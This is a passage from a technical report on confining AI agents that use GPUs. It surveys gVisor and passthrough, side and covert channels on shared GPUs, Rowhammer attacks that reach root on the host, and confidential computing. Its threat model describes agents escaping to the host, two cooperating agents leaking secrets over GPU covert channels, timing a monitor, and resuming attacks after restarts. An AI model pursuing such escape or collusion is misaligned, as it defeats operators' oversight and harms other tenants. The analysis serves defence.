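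Filtering also ties gVisor to particular drivers. NVIDIA doesn't promise to keep the interface between its library and driver stable, so gVisor may have to support each version separately. When gVisor (2023) introduced the feature, its developers had tested only some programs on four GPU models. Google Cloud still supports only the latest and default driver versions for each release of its Kubernetes service. An operator elsewhere might have to wait for gVisor to support a patched driver before installing it, even if the patch fixes a flaw the agent could exploit.

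Passthrough is the stronger choice for an agent that may try to escape to the host, because it takes the driver out of the host's kernel. gVisor is much better than giving the GPU to an ordinary container, and it suits operators who can't run virtual machines. But its filter can't make a GPU safe to share. Google Cloud tells customers not to let sandboxes take turns on the same GPU, because the GPU doesn't fully isolate them from each other.

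## Does sharing a GPU leak data between its users?

Google Cloud's warning matters because many operators share GPUs. A data-centre GPU can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and an agent that occasionally trains a small model leaves most of it idle. NVIDIA offers four main ways to divide one GPU among several programs, and some separate the programs far better than others.

### Four ways to share

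Time-slicing is the default. The GPU's scheduler gives one program the whole chip for a few milliseconds, then moves on to the next. Each program has its own memory addresses, so it can't simply read another's data, but it can still take up most of the memory.

Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at once. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes MPS as dividing the GPU logically, not physically. Each program gets a quota of compute units and memory, and it can run on any of the GPU's compute units as long as it stays within that quota.

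A virtual GPU, which NVIDIA sells as vGPU, is meant for virtual machines. Software in the hypervisor gives each virtual machine a fixed portion of the GPU's memory, and each virtual machine runs its own driver. They still take turns on the compute units. Jin, Guo and Zhang, in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, list Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud among the providers that rent out virtual machines with virtual GPUs.

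Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a GPU's hardware into up to seven partitions, each with its own compute units, memory and portion of the main cache. Programs in different partitions run at the same time. NVIDIA introduced the feature in 2020 and offers it only on server GPUs. Operators often assign the partitions to containers. Every tenant then still uses the same NVIDIA driver in the host's kernel, so a flaw in that driver can let an agent escape to the host.

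| Method | Memory | Main cache | Compute units | Faults | What stays common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Separate addresses, no quotas | Shared | Whole GPU, in turns | No guaranteed separation | Nearly everything, including the driver |
| MPS | Separate addresses on recent GPUs, optional quotas | Shared | Quotas, used at the same time | One program's fatal error can stop the others | Caches, memory bandwidth, scheduler, video engines, driver |
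| Virtual GPU | Fixed portion for each virtual machine | Shared | Whole GPU, in turns | Separate guest drivers, but a failure of the whole GPU affects everyone | Caches, scheduler, the host's management software |
| MIG | Fixed portion with its own controllers | Own portion | Own units | Mostly stay within the partition | The link to main memory, some control hardware, often the driver |

### Data left behind

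In the simplest kind of leak, one program leaves data on the GPU and the next program reads it. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes such a flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Each compute unit in a GPU has a small, fast working area called local memory. The affected GPUs didn't clear it between programs, so a program could read what the previous one left. The attacker only needed permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU, and the leak worked across containers.

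On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, each run of the attacking program recovered about 5.5 MB. The researchers tried it against a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers. The chatbot leaked about 181 MB per answer, enough to reconstruct the text with a few repeated, missing or wrong words. Two conditions made the attack easier. The chatbot ran a publicly available model, so the attacker could get the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) elsewhere, and the researchers had replaced part of the chatbot's software with a more typical version that kept more data in local memory.

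By January 2024, vendors had fixed only some of the affected devices. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but the M2 MacBook Air still seemed to leak. Qualcomm had new firmware for some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. AMD planned to release protections in March 2024 but leave them off by default, according to SecurityWeek, so the operator of a shared AMD machine should check whether they are on. Programs can also clear their own local memory when they finish, but much GPU code sits in libraries that users can't easily inspect, and the compiler may remove the clearing step because it appears to do nothing.

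NVIDIA and Arm said that their GPUs were not affected, and Trail of Bits saw no leak on Intel hardware. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the research paper named after the flaw, notes that previous studies had found NVIDIA GPUs leaking leftover data between programs, and even between virtualised environments. Those findings may have prompted NVIDIA to fix the problem earlier.

Later work suggests that hardware partitions stop this kind of leak. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) lists LeftoverLocals among the attacks that fail when attacker and victim are in different MIG partitions, because the two no longer share the component that leaks. The paper's own attack infers what a neighbour is doing from small changes in timing. Like the other 2026 attacks described below, it recovers no data directly.

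### What timing gives away

*Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) lists three things a timing attack normally needs. The victim's work must depend on the secret, the hardware must turn that dependence into something measurable, and the attacker must be able to work back from the measurements to the secret. In the GPU studies, attackers usually do the last part with machine learning. They record timings for a list of known models or websites, train a classifier on the timings, and use it to label the victim's activity.

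Time-slicing gives such an attacker a signal even if the programs use no other component at the same moment. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) tested three consumer GPUs (the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080 and 4090) with the attacker running as an ordinary program beside the victim. The scheduler sets a maximum length for each turn, but a program with little to do uses less. The attacker's wait for its next turn therefore depends on how much work the victim has.

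The researchers used these waits to identify which of 20 image-recognition models the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (An F1 score combines how often the attacker's guesses are right with the share of true cases the attacker finds.) The score barely changed when the victim trained on pictures the attacker had never seen. They also identified which of 200 websites a victim was opening in Chrome, with 92% accuracy under ordinary time-slicing and 94% with MPS switched on. Kim and colleagues call the first result "model recovery", but the attacker only picks the model's design from a list and learns nothing about its weights.

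NVIDIA acknowledged the findings. It said such leaks are hard to remove entirely without a large loss of performance, and advised users with very sensitive work to use MIG or confidential computing.

A shared GPU can still leak information between tenants when each has its own virtual machine. Jin and colleagues showed this in a study presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, using an NVIDIA A10, a common choice for virtual GPUs in public clouds. Attacker and victim had separate virtual machines, each with a third of the GPU's memory. The leak came through the GPU's translation buffer, a small store of recently used translations from programs' memory addresses to physical locations. All the virtual machines share this buffer, and its contents remain when the GPU switches between them, so the attacker can measure how many of its own entries the victim has displaced.

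The attack identified which of 100 websites a victim was opening on a virtual desktop, with 91% accuracy on average. The attacker was right in all 20 tests for 44 of the sites, but in only 45% of tests for the worst two. In the video game Counter-Strike 2, the attacker could also tell which of six hiding places an opponent was using. NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug, though it said newer GPUs would separate the buffers better.

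In 2024, Miao and colleagues had already found a signal that crossed MIG partitions on an A100. MIG gives each partition its own path to the GPU's memory, but all the partitions share the PCIe link, which carries data between the GPU and the computer's main memory. An attacker in one partition could observe traffic on this link and identify which of 12 language models was running in another, with 93.75% accuracy.

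That result depended on the victim keeping some of its model in main memory, so that weights kept moving across the link. A model that fits in its partition's memory produces very little traffic to observe. Under MPS, the same researchers also identified which of 40 websites with videos a victim was visiting, with 89% accuracy, by measuring the load on a desktop GPU's video decoder. They reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024, and the company acknowledged receipt.

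### How a signal crossed a partitioned cache

MIG stops the older cache attacks, which depended on one program pushing out another's data. The attacker fills part of a shared cache, waits, and then checks which of its data has gone. The missing data reveals which parts of the cache the victim used. Under MIG, each partition has its own portion of the main cache, so the victim cannot displace the attacker's data. Gu and colleagues found on an H100 that ordinary reads, writes and calculations in one partition never displaced data in another. The one exception they found was that the GPU emptied the cache in every partition when a program shut down its connection to the GPU, but this happens too rarely to be of much use to an attacker.

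But even when the cache is partitioned, a command in one partition can still affect another partition's portion. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program's earlier reads and writes finish before its later ones begin. On the H100, a barrier in one partition also triggers activity in the other partitions' portions of the cache, which makes a certain type of read there about 0.7% slower. No data moves between partitions, and an attacker who measures the slowdown learns only that a barrier has occurred, not which addresses the victim used.

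That is useful because barriers accompany ordinary work. GPU programs run as a series of short tasks (which programmers call kernels, though they have nothing to do with an operating system's kernel), and on the H100, starting a task triggers barriers automatically. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, started about 19,000 tasks to answer one request. Different models start tasks in different rhythms, and the rhythm changes when a model finishes reading the prompt and begins to write. An attacker in another partition, with no special privileges, could infer several facts about the victim's use of a language model:

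- Which of 20 models it was running, with an average F1 score of 94.3%.
- How long the answer was. For GPT-Neo's answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker got the exact number 97.4% of the time.
- Roughly how long the prompt was, for some models. Llama 3.2 1B read its prompts too quickly for this to work.
- What kind of task it might be, since a summary, for example, usually combines a long prompt with a short answer.

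The attacker did not recover any words from the prompt or the answer. The length measurements also relied on the victim handling one request at a time. If a busy service handled many requests together, an attacker would see a set of answer lengths without knowing which prompt each belonged to.

Gu and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA in June 2025. The company asked them to wait three months before publishing and gave no details of any planned fix for H100-generation GPUs. It said that MIG on the newer Blackwell generation has stronger isolation, which makes the signal harder to distinguish from noise. AMD has a similar partitioning feature, which the researchers couldn't test. After its own investigation, AMD planned to advise customers to follow established practice against side channels.

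The newest attack exploits a feature of NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines a processor and a GPU. The GH200 uses hardware counters to track which data in the processor's memory the GPU uses often, and moves that data to the GPU's memory. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found in *PAGE404* that all the MIG partitions share these counters and the driver code that responds to them.

In tests by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, an attacker in one partition could distinguish 10 GPU programs with 94% accuracy and estimate how many tokens a language model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attacker could also infer something about a tenant that used only the processor. NVIDIA said it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share the module's internal link. The researchers reply that their attack doesn't require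 tenants to share the link.

### Two agents on one GPU

All of these side channels are relevant to the neighbour test. An agent that used them to spy on another tenant would learn which model the tenant runs, how long the model's answers are or which websites the tenant visits. That is a real loss of privacy, but many operators could probably tolerate it, and it gives the agent no control over anything.

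A shared GPU can also serve as a covert channel through which a confined agent could send data out. Suppose an operator gives one agent confidential data and cuts off its network access, while another agent on the same GPU can still use the internet. If the two cooperate, the first can encode the data by varying its load on the GPU, and the second can read the changes and pass the data on. Because the sender chooses what to send, it can transmit exact data rather than hints about its activity. The connected agent can also use the channel to send instructions to the isolated one.

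The damage depends on how fast the data leaks. At an illustrative 1,000 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about a quarter of a second, and a page of text, at roughly 3,000 characters of 8 bits each, in about 24 seconds. A terabyte of model weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 250 years.

Published rates must be adjusted for errors before they can be compared. Gu and colleagues multiply the raw rate by 1 − *H*(*e*), where *e* is the fraction of bits that arrive wrong and *H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*). A channel with no errors keeps its full rate, while one with half its bits wrong has a useful rate of zero, because its output is no better than random guessing. The table applies the same formula to the fastest MIG channels in the other two studies, which had error rates of about 3% and 5%. For the video decoder, the table gives the raw rate.

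| Shared component | Useful bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoder under MPS (Miao and colleagues) | 2 | 2 minutes | 127,000 years |
| Illustrative rate | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Memory barriers across MIG (Gu and colleagues) | 1,570 | 0.16 seconds | 160 years |
| PCIe link across MIG (Miao and colleagues) | 5,400 | 0.05 seconds | 47 years |
| Memory counters across MIG (Nazaraliyev and colleagues) | 11,000 | 0.02 seconds | 23 years |

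All of these channels are too slow to carry out a large model's weights in any useful time, but they could carry a password, a short message or a key, and even the slowest could send the key in a couple of minutes. A gigabyte would take about three months at 1,000 bits per second and about eight days at the highest rate in the table, so an agent that runs for weeks could in principle send one. Lampson's compromise of accepting some leakage and limiting its rate therefore protects model weights but does very little to protect keys.

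A side-channel attack can also fail on a chip where a covert channel works. On the A100, starting a task doesn't trigger barriers, so Gu and colleagues could not spy on a neighbour's language model. But barriers that a sender issued deliberately still affected other partitions, and the researchers' covert channel worked. An operator who read only that the spying attack fails on the A100 could wrongly conclude that the GPU also stops two cooperating agents from communicating.

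### How much do laboratory results prove?

The researchers tested these attacks under favorable conditions. They usually controlled both the attacker and the victim, ran little else on the GPU, and knew that the victim would choose from a fixed list of models or websites. A real victim may open a site that isn't on the list or run a newly released model. The attacker must also get onto the same GPU as the victim and have enough time to make recordings.

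Noise from other programs on the GPU weakens these attacks. When Kim and colleagues added it, their average F1 score for identifying models fell from about 94% to 74%. The score was 86% when the amount of background work matched that in their recordings, but fell to 50% in the worst case where it differed. A score of 50% is still ten times better than guessing among 20 models, but it's a poor basis for a precise attack.

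Other evidence suggests that these attacks could work in real clouds. Jin and colleagues trained their classifier in one virtual machine and tested it against another, which is close to what a real attacker would have to do. They argue that clouds have less background activity than one might expect, because providers put only a few tenants on each GPU and customers give up expensive machines as soon as they finish. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) cites earlier studies in which public cloud customers placed their programs on the same host as a target and confirmed that they had done so.

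The objection is much weaker for covert channels. The sender and receiver agree on their signals, so they don't need to collect recordings of a victim or guess from a list. They may not have to find each other either, since an operator who runs many copies of an agent on one cluster may put them side by side. Background work slows such a channel but doesn't stop it. In tests by Gu and colleagues, two other busy workloads cut the rate from 1,570 to as little as 770 bits per second, which is still enough to send a 256-bit key in a third of a second.

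None of these studies reports testing whether an AI agent could set up such a channel by itself. But an agent would not have to invent one, because Gu, Jin, Kim and Nazaraliyev, each with colleagues, have published code for their work, though Kim and colleagues withheld their trained classifiers. The studies suggest that spying on a stranger in a public cloud is possible but laborious, and that signalling between two cooperating programs on one GPU is a practical risk when the secret is small.

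### Defences and their costs

MIG is the best general protection for a GPU that several tenants must share. It stops the scheduling attack and the older cache attacks, and it separates the memory that LeftoverLocals exploited. However, it makes sharing less flexible, because a busy partition can't borrow compute units from an idle one. It also doesn't suit virtual desktops, because its partitions don't support graphics software, according to Jin and colleagues. MIG doesn't close the three channels across partitions in the table above, and it isn't clear that NVIDIA's plan to combine it with confidential computing would. Gu and colleagues could not test the combination because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver.

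Where MIG isn't available, the scheduler could give every program turns of equal length, whether it needs them or not. The attacker's wait would no longer depend on the victim's work, but the GPU would sit idle for part of many turns. Clearing the translation buffer after each turn would completely stop the attack by Jin and colleagues, but they think it may be too slow for production use because every program would have to rebuild its entries several hundred times a second. Only NVIDIA could add this feature, because its virtual GPU software is closed. Dividing the PCIe link into fixed shares would close that channel but would also waste capacity.

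A tenant can also hide its own activity. It could add random barriers to its program, which would slow its memory accesses considerably, or run the barriers in a second partition, which it would have to pay for. It could combine many short tasks into a few long ones, but that takes a lot of engineering and is especially hard when the program relies on closed libraries. None of these measures stops a sender from deliberately leaking a secret.

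Removing precise clocks is easy but unreliable, because attackers tend to find other ways to measure time. Detection is also difficult, because the program Kim and colleagues used does almost nothing except wait, so it doesn't cause the unusual hardware activity that existing detectors rely on. Its endless series of identical small tasks might reveal it, but someone would first have to build a detector for that pattern.

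Giving each tenant a separate GPU removes every channel inside the GPU, but wastes whatever share of the chip the tenant leaves unused. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* shows that programs on different GPUs in one machine can still affect each other's timing, because both GPUs use the host's main memory. Avoiding this interference requires putting the tenants on separate machines.

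Careful scheduling may help an operator of agents more than any of these hardware changes. A covert channel is useful only if someone at the other end can pass the data on. An operator can therefore apply the same network rules to every agent on a machine, so that an isolated agent never runs beside one with internet access, and can keep both away from tenants it doesn't trust. It should also keep the model that monitors an agent off that agent's GPU, since even coarse timing could reveal when the monitor is active. These measures limit where jobs can run, but they need no new hardware and don't require knowing which shared component will leak next. They don't stop attacks that change a neighbour's data, which need a different defence.

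## Can a program on a GPU corrupt memory and take over the machine?

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data in memory without writing to it. The attacking program accesses its own memory so often that bits flip in the memory next to it, which may belong to another program or to the system. Researchers first described the effect in ordinary computer memory in 2014. In five studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers progressed from the first bit flips on a separate graphics card to full control of the host.

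### How reading memory can change it

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. Reading any part of a row means activating the whole row, which slightly disturbs the rows beside it and makes their cells leak charge faster. All cells leak, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a cell in an adjacent row can lose so much charge that its bit changes.

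Flipping a bit this way has taken fewer activations as chips have become denser. It took about 139,000 in DDR3 memory and about 10,000 in DDR4, two types that ordinary processors use. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a minimum of about 12,300 on a GPU. Modern chips try to detect rows that a program activates suspiciously often and refresh the neighbouring rows early, but they can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers hide the harmful accesses among many harmless ones.

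None of these accesses requires a system call, so neither Docker's filter nor gVisor's can detect the hammering.

### From a model's weights to the map of memory

GPUHammer tested an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. With error correction switched off, it hammered four of the card's memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bit flips.

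Flipping a single bit in GPU memory was enough to ruin another program's image-recognition model. The attacker and victim ran as ordinary programs that took turns on the GPU, and the victim's models stored their weights as 16-bit numbers. Flipping the top bit of a weight's exponent from 0 to 1 typically multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used model, from 80% to less than 0.1%. But two of the four flips the researchers tried landed in less important bits and had almost no effect. The attack also relied on a memory manager that quickly gives one program's freed memory to the next.

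A flip in a page table can do far more damage. A page table maps a program's addresses to physical locations in memory and keeps one program away from another's data. NVIDIA GPUs store page tables in their own memory, where Rowhammer can change them. If a flip makes one of a program's addresses lead to one of its own page tables, the program can edit that table and reach everything in the GPU's memory. Page tables can also refer to the host's main memory, so the attacker can try to read and write that through the GPU. The IOMMU, which limits the parts of main memory a GPU can reach, is supposed to stop this.

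### Three routes to the host

In three studies presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, researchers used bit flips in page tables to attack the host. Each attack started from a program whose only special privilege was permission to use the GPU.

*GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) tested 25 cards and found bit flips on 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, so the card in the GPUHammer study was not unusually vulnerable. With error correction off, the attack gained read and write access to all of the host's memory in 63 seconds on average, not counting the time to find a suitable flip on the card. The paper's stated assumptions don't mention the IOMMU, but a later study, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), reports that GDDRHammer and GeForge both ran with it off.

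*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, corrupted a higher level of the map and gained root on the host. According to their slides, the attack reaches host memory "Without IOMMU". Tom's Hardware has this backwards, reporting that GeForge works "even when" the IOMMU is disabled. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 desktop card and 202 on an RTX A6000. These figures are sometimes attributed to GPUHammer, which found only eight flips and did not test an RTX 3060.

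Many machines run with the IOMMU off, as the attack requires. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), it is off by default in a computer's firmware settings.

Turning on the IOMMU would stop GDDRHammer and GeForge from reaching the host, but not the attack that *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated on an RTX A6000. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some of the host's memory, including areas where NVIDIA's driver expects messages from the GPU. The driver used some of the contents of those messages without proper checks. An attacker who controlled the GPU could therefore write false data where the IOMMU allowed it, exploit memory-safety flaws in the driver, and become root on the host.

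| Attack | Cards with flips | Error correction | IOMMU | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not involved | Ruined another program's model |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On (A6000 only) | On | Root on the host |

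GPUBreach also shows that a program can steal data from others sharing the GPU without touching the host. The researchers read a cryptography library's secret keys and a language model's weights from GPU memory. A program that controls the GPU's page tables can read such data directly, without using a slow timing channel.

The driver flaws should be easier to fix than the memory, because the driver could check everything it receives from the GPU before using it. The researchers' exploit worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. NVIDIA has since released newer drivers with many security patches, but doesn't appear to have said which version, if any, fixes these flaws. When the researchers reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its existing notice about Rowhammer. Google paid them a $600 bounty, compared with $250,000 for Januscape, which suggests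 it saw little risk to its own services.

### What error correction stops

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits alongside the data. On the RTX A6000, one check byte appears to protect each 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit or detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, in which case the GPU changes the wrong bit and continues running.

ECC takes up about 6% of the card's memory. In the GPUHammer tests, it reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12% and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Operators often leave it off to avoid this loss of memory and speed. GPUBreach found two cloud providers that rented out workstation GPUs with ECC off by default, and the provider that supplied three of the four cards for GPUThor didn't let customers turn ECC on.

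Since July 2025, NVIDIA has recommended ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer. This was good advice against the first four attacks, because their flips were so rare that two almost never fell in the same 16-byte block. If *n* flips land at random among *N* blocks, the expected number of pairs in the same block is about *n*²/(2*N*). Four banks of an RTX A6000 hold about 34 million blocks. GDDRHammer produced 379 flips in four banks, so the expected number of pairs is about 0.002. GPUThor produced 57,247 flips in four banks of the same model of card, about 150 times as many. Because the expected number of pairs grows with the square of the number of flips, it rose about 23,000-fold to about 49, and the researchers found 53.

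The GPUThor researchers then switched ECC on and hammered four banks of their RTX A6000 again. They caused 94 errors that the GPU detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it corrected wrongly without detecting the mistake. They used the triple flip to become root on the host, even though both ECC and the IOMMU were on. The attack got past the IOMMU with the GPUBreach method, so a repaired driver should block this route to the host, but the attacker would still control the GPU's memory.

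An attacker could exploit even detected errors, because the GPU can take up to 10 milliseconds to stop every program after one, and the corrupted map remains usable until then. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for an attack. The researchers could use these to gain root only with the IOMMU off, because GPUBreach's method of bypassing it would have taken too long.

ECC is still worth its overhead. The GPUThor attack took about a minute on each of the four cards with ECC off. With ECC on, the researchers needed about four days to find usable flips on the RTX A6000, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes. The result with both protections on also depends on one triple flip found on one card.

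A four-day search may be too long for an agent with a short job, but not for one that trains models for weeks. Restarting the agent in a fresh sandbox might not help much, because the weak memory cells stay in the same places. If the agent had saved its notes and returned to the same card, it could continue the search.

ECC can also warn an operator that something is wrong, because the GPU counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in that count is a good reason to stop a job and inspect it, though GPUThor cautions that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Failed attempts are harder to miss, since the hammering crashed the GPU about once an hour, stopping everything running on it. Each crash also used up one of the card's spare memory rows, and after 18 hours the card reported a fault that made it eligible for replacement. An agent could therefore put an expensive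 card out of service without reaching the host.

### Which GPUs are vulnerable?

Researchers have demonstrated the attacks on a narrow range of hardware. Every card with published bit flips uses GDDR6 memory and belongs to NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which dates from 2020. Most data-centre GPUs for training large models instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips sit in stacks next to the processor.

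| GPUs | Memory | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060, RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| RTX 3080 (laptop), A10, L4, L40 | GDDR6 | Tested, no flips |
| RTX 6000 Ada | GDDR6 or GDDR6X (the studies disagree) | Tested, no flips |
| RTX 4090 | GDDR6X | Tested, no flips |
| A30, A100 | HBM2, HBM2e | Tested, no flips |
| H100, B100 | HBM3, HBM3e | Not in these tests |
| RTX 5090 | GDDR7 | Not in these tests |

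The table draws on the tests in GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUThor. It gives some reassurance about the A100 and about the A10, L4 and L40, which are common in data centres for running models. But a test without flips shows only that one pattern of accesses failed to cause any. GPUThor reports 22 flips on its researchers' own RTX A6000 with the older GPUHammer method, compared with 57,247 with their new one. The researchers also tested only about 1 GB of memory on each of the cards that showed no flips.

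Rowhammer can in principle flip bits in HBM too. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations, although those tests used special equipment rather than a program on a GPU. The memory chips in the H100, B100 and RTX 5090 have built-in error correction, which should hide single bit flips, but Rowhammer attacks on DDR5 memory have already defeated a similar protection. According to Lin and colleagues, NVIDIA's notice lists the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected.

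### Giving an agent a GPU

An agent that can run programs on a vulnerable GPU already has everything it needs to attempt these attacks. They don't require a malicious container image, unlike the flaws in NVIDIA's container toolkit, and much of the attack code is public. None of the five studies tested whether an AI agent could carry out such an attack, but several models have adapted published exploits to new conditions, so operators shouldn't rely on the attacks being too difficult for an agent.

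The simplest precaution is not to give untrusted agents the Ampere workstation cards. Using an A100 or L4 instead avoids the demonstrated risk, though these cards may still have the underlying weakness. An operator who already owns RTX A6000s can turn on both ECC and the IOMMU, update the driver, and keep other tenants and valuable secrets off any card that an agent uses.

gVisor would probably help little, because in GPUBreach the harmful data reaches the driver through shared memory, which gVisor doesn't inspect. Passing the whole GPU through to a virtual machine should work better, since an attacker who exploited the driver would still have to escape from the virtual machine. The GPUThor researchers ran some of their experiments on rented GPUs inside virtual machines and reported no escape to the provider's host, but they weren't trying to achieve one.

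Lin and colleagues argued in 2025 that MIG would block GPUHammer, because tenants in different partitions don't share a memory bank and so can't flip each other's bits. That argument doesn't show that MIG would stop the later attacks, in which a program corrupts its own page tables. Such a program might be able to reach outside its partition if the page tables, rather than the hardware, enforce the partition's limits. The GPUBreach study marks both MIG and confidential computing as "Unknown".

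## Does confidential computing confine an agent?

GPUBreach leaves open whether confidential computing would stop its attack. A more basic problem is that confidential computing protects a workload from the machine's operator and host software, while confinement protects the host and the outside world from the workload. Running an agent in a confidential VM, whose memory the host can't read or secretly change, therefore does little to confine it. The technology is more useful for protecting things an agent might attack, such as a model's weights or the program that monitors the agent.

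### An agent inside a confidential VM

On the host test, an agent with root inside a confidential VM is about as well confined as it would be in an ordinary VM, since it can still attack the simulated devices and the host's network code. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), describes new processor features that isolate the VM from a malicious hypervisor, but leaves the protection of the hypervisor to "traditional methods".

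If the agent has a GPU, confidential mode requires GPU passthrough, which keeps NVIDIA's driver out of the host's kernel. But passthrough provides this benefit even without encryption.

Confidential computing can protect an agent's neighbours, the other workloads on the same host, if they run in their own confidential VMs. An agent that takes over the host then sees their data only in encrypted form. Running the agent in a confidential VM adds nothing to this protection, and neighbours can still leak information through processor caches they share with the agent.

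Confidential computing does not change the result of the outward test. The agent in the Claude Cowork case could have uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account just as easily from a confidential VM.

The host can also still shut the agent down. It can stop the virtual machine, cut its network connection or disconnect its GPU, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a workload will keep running. Customers may see that as a limitation, but it is useful to an operator who needs to stop an agent.

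### Encrypted memory and attestation

An ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in the virtual machines (VMs) it runs. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, the two main processor technologies for confidential VMs, remove that ability. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that each confidential VM gets its own temporary encryption key. An engine in the processor encrypts the VM's data on the way to memory and decrypts it on the way back, so the host can read only the encrypted version.

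Encryption alone doesn't stop the host from corrupting the data or replacing it with an older copy. SEV-SNP therefore records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks the host from writing to those pages. TDX instead detects the change when the virtual machine next reads the data.

Customers can use attestation to check that the protection is on. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded at launch and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the expected one. A model's owner can send encrypted weights to a rented machine and release the decryption key only after this check succeeds. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, part of a design for running proprietary models on customers' own machines, tells operators to test that the check fails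 when it should, for example after someone alters the virtual machine's files or switches off the GPU's confidential mode.

A successful check proves only that specific software started on specific hardware. The software may still have flaws, and the check doesn't cover programs that an agent writes later.

### How NVIDIA extends the protection to a GPU

A GPU can't read a confidential VM's encrypted memory, and the PCIe link between them runs through hardware that the host controls. NVIDIA's server GPUs since the H100 have a confidential mode that deals with both problems. The trust boundary includes the virtual machine, with its kernel and NVIDIA driver, as well as the processor, the GPU and the GPU's firmware. The hypervisor, the host's operating system and the PCIe link are outside it.

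Data reaches the GPU in four stages:

1. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic (44 of them on an H100).
2. Software in the virtual machine checks a signed report from the GPU. The report contains up to 64 fingerprints of firmware and settings, which the software compares with values that NVIDIA publishes. The GPU accepts work only after the check.
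3. The driver encrypts the data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", a piece of memory that the host and the GPU can both read.
4. The GPU copies the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

Results return by the same route. Both ends also count messages, so the GPU rejects an old message if the host resends it.

An H100 doesn't encrypt the data in its memory, because a firewall in the GPU is supposed to keep the host out. Gu, Valdez and colleagues tested another part of this firewall by trying to read about four million addresses that the GPU uses for control. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of them returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 addresses) in confidential mode. NVIDIA doesn't document these 1,042 addresses, so the researchers couldn't tell what all of them are for and asked the company to explain why they remain readable.

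*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the later B100 adds encryption for the GPU's memory and for NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. On earlier Hopper machines, which use the H100 and its relatives, a customer can have eight GPUs in one confidential VM, but the traffic between them is unencrypted. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that attestation on the newer B300 lets a tenant check the GPUs, but not yet the host software that manages the connections between them or how that software has set up the routing.

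Confidential computing only slightly slows programs that compute a lot and move little data. *Confidential LLM Inference* measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput when running language models on an H100, and the loss shrank as the work per request grew. On CPUs alone, throughput fell by less than 10% and latency rose by less than 20%. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises up to 98% of normal performance, which is a best case from a company selling the feature.

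Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting transfers and from a longer delay each time a program starts a task on the GPU. An agent that keeps moving data between main memory and the GPU would therefore slow down by more than these figures. Newer hardware can encrypt the PCIe link directly, without the bounce buffer, but the processor and the GPU must both support this.

### What it can protect from an agent

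Model developers usually keep their weights secret by running models on machines they control. NVIDIA promotes confidential computing as a way to run those models in a customer's data centre without letting the customer copy them. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties who don't trust one another: the model's owner, the data's owner and whoever runs the machines.

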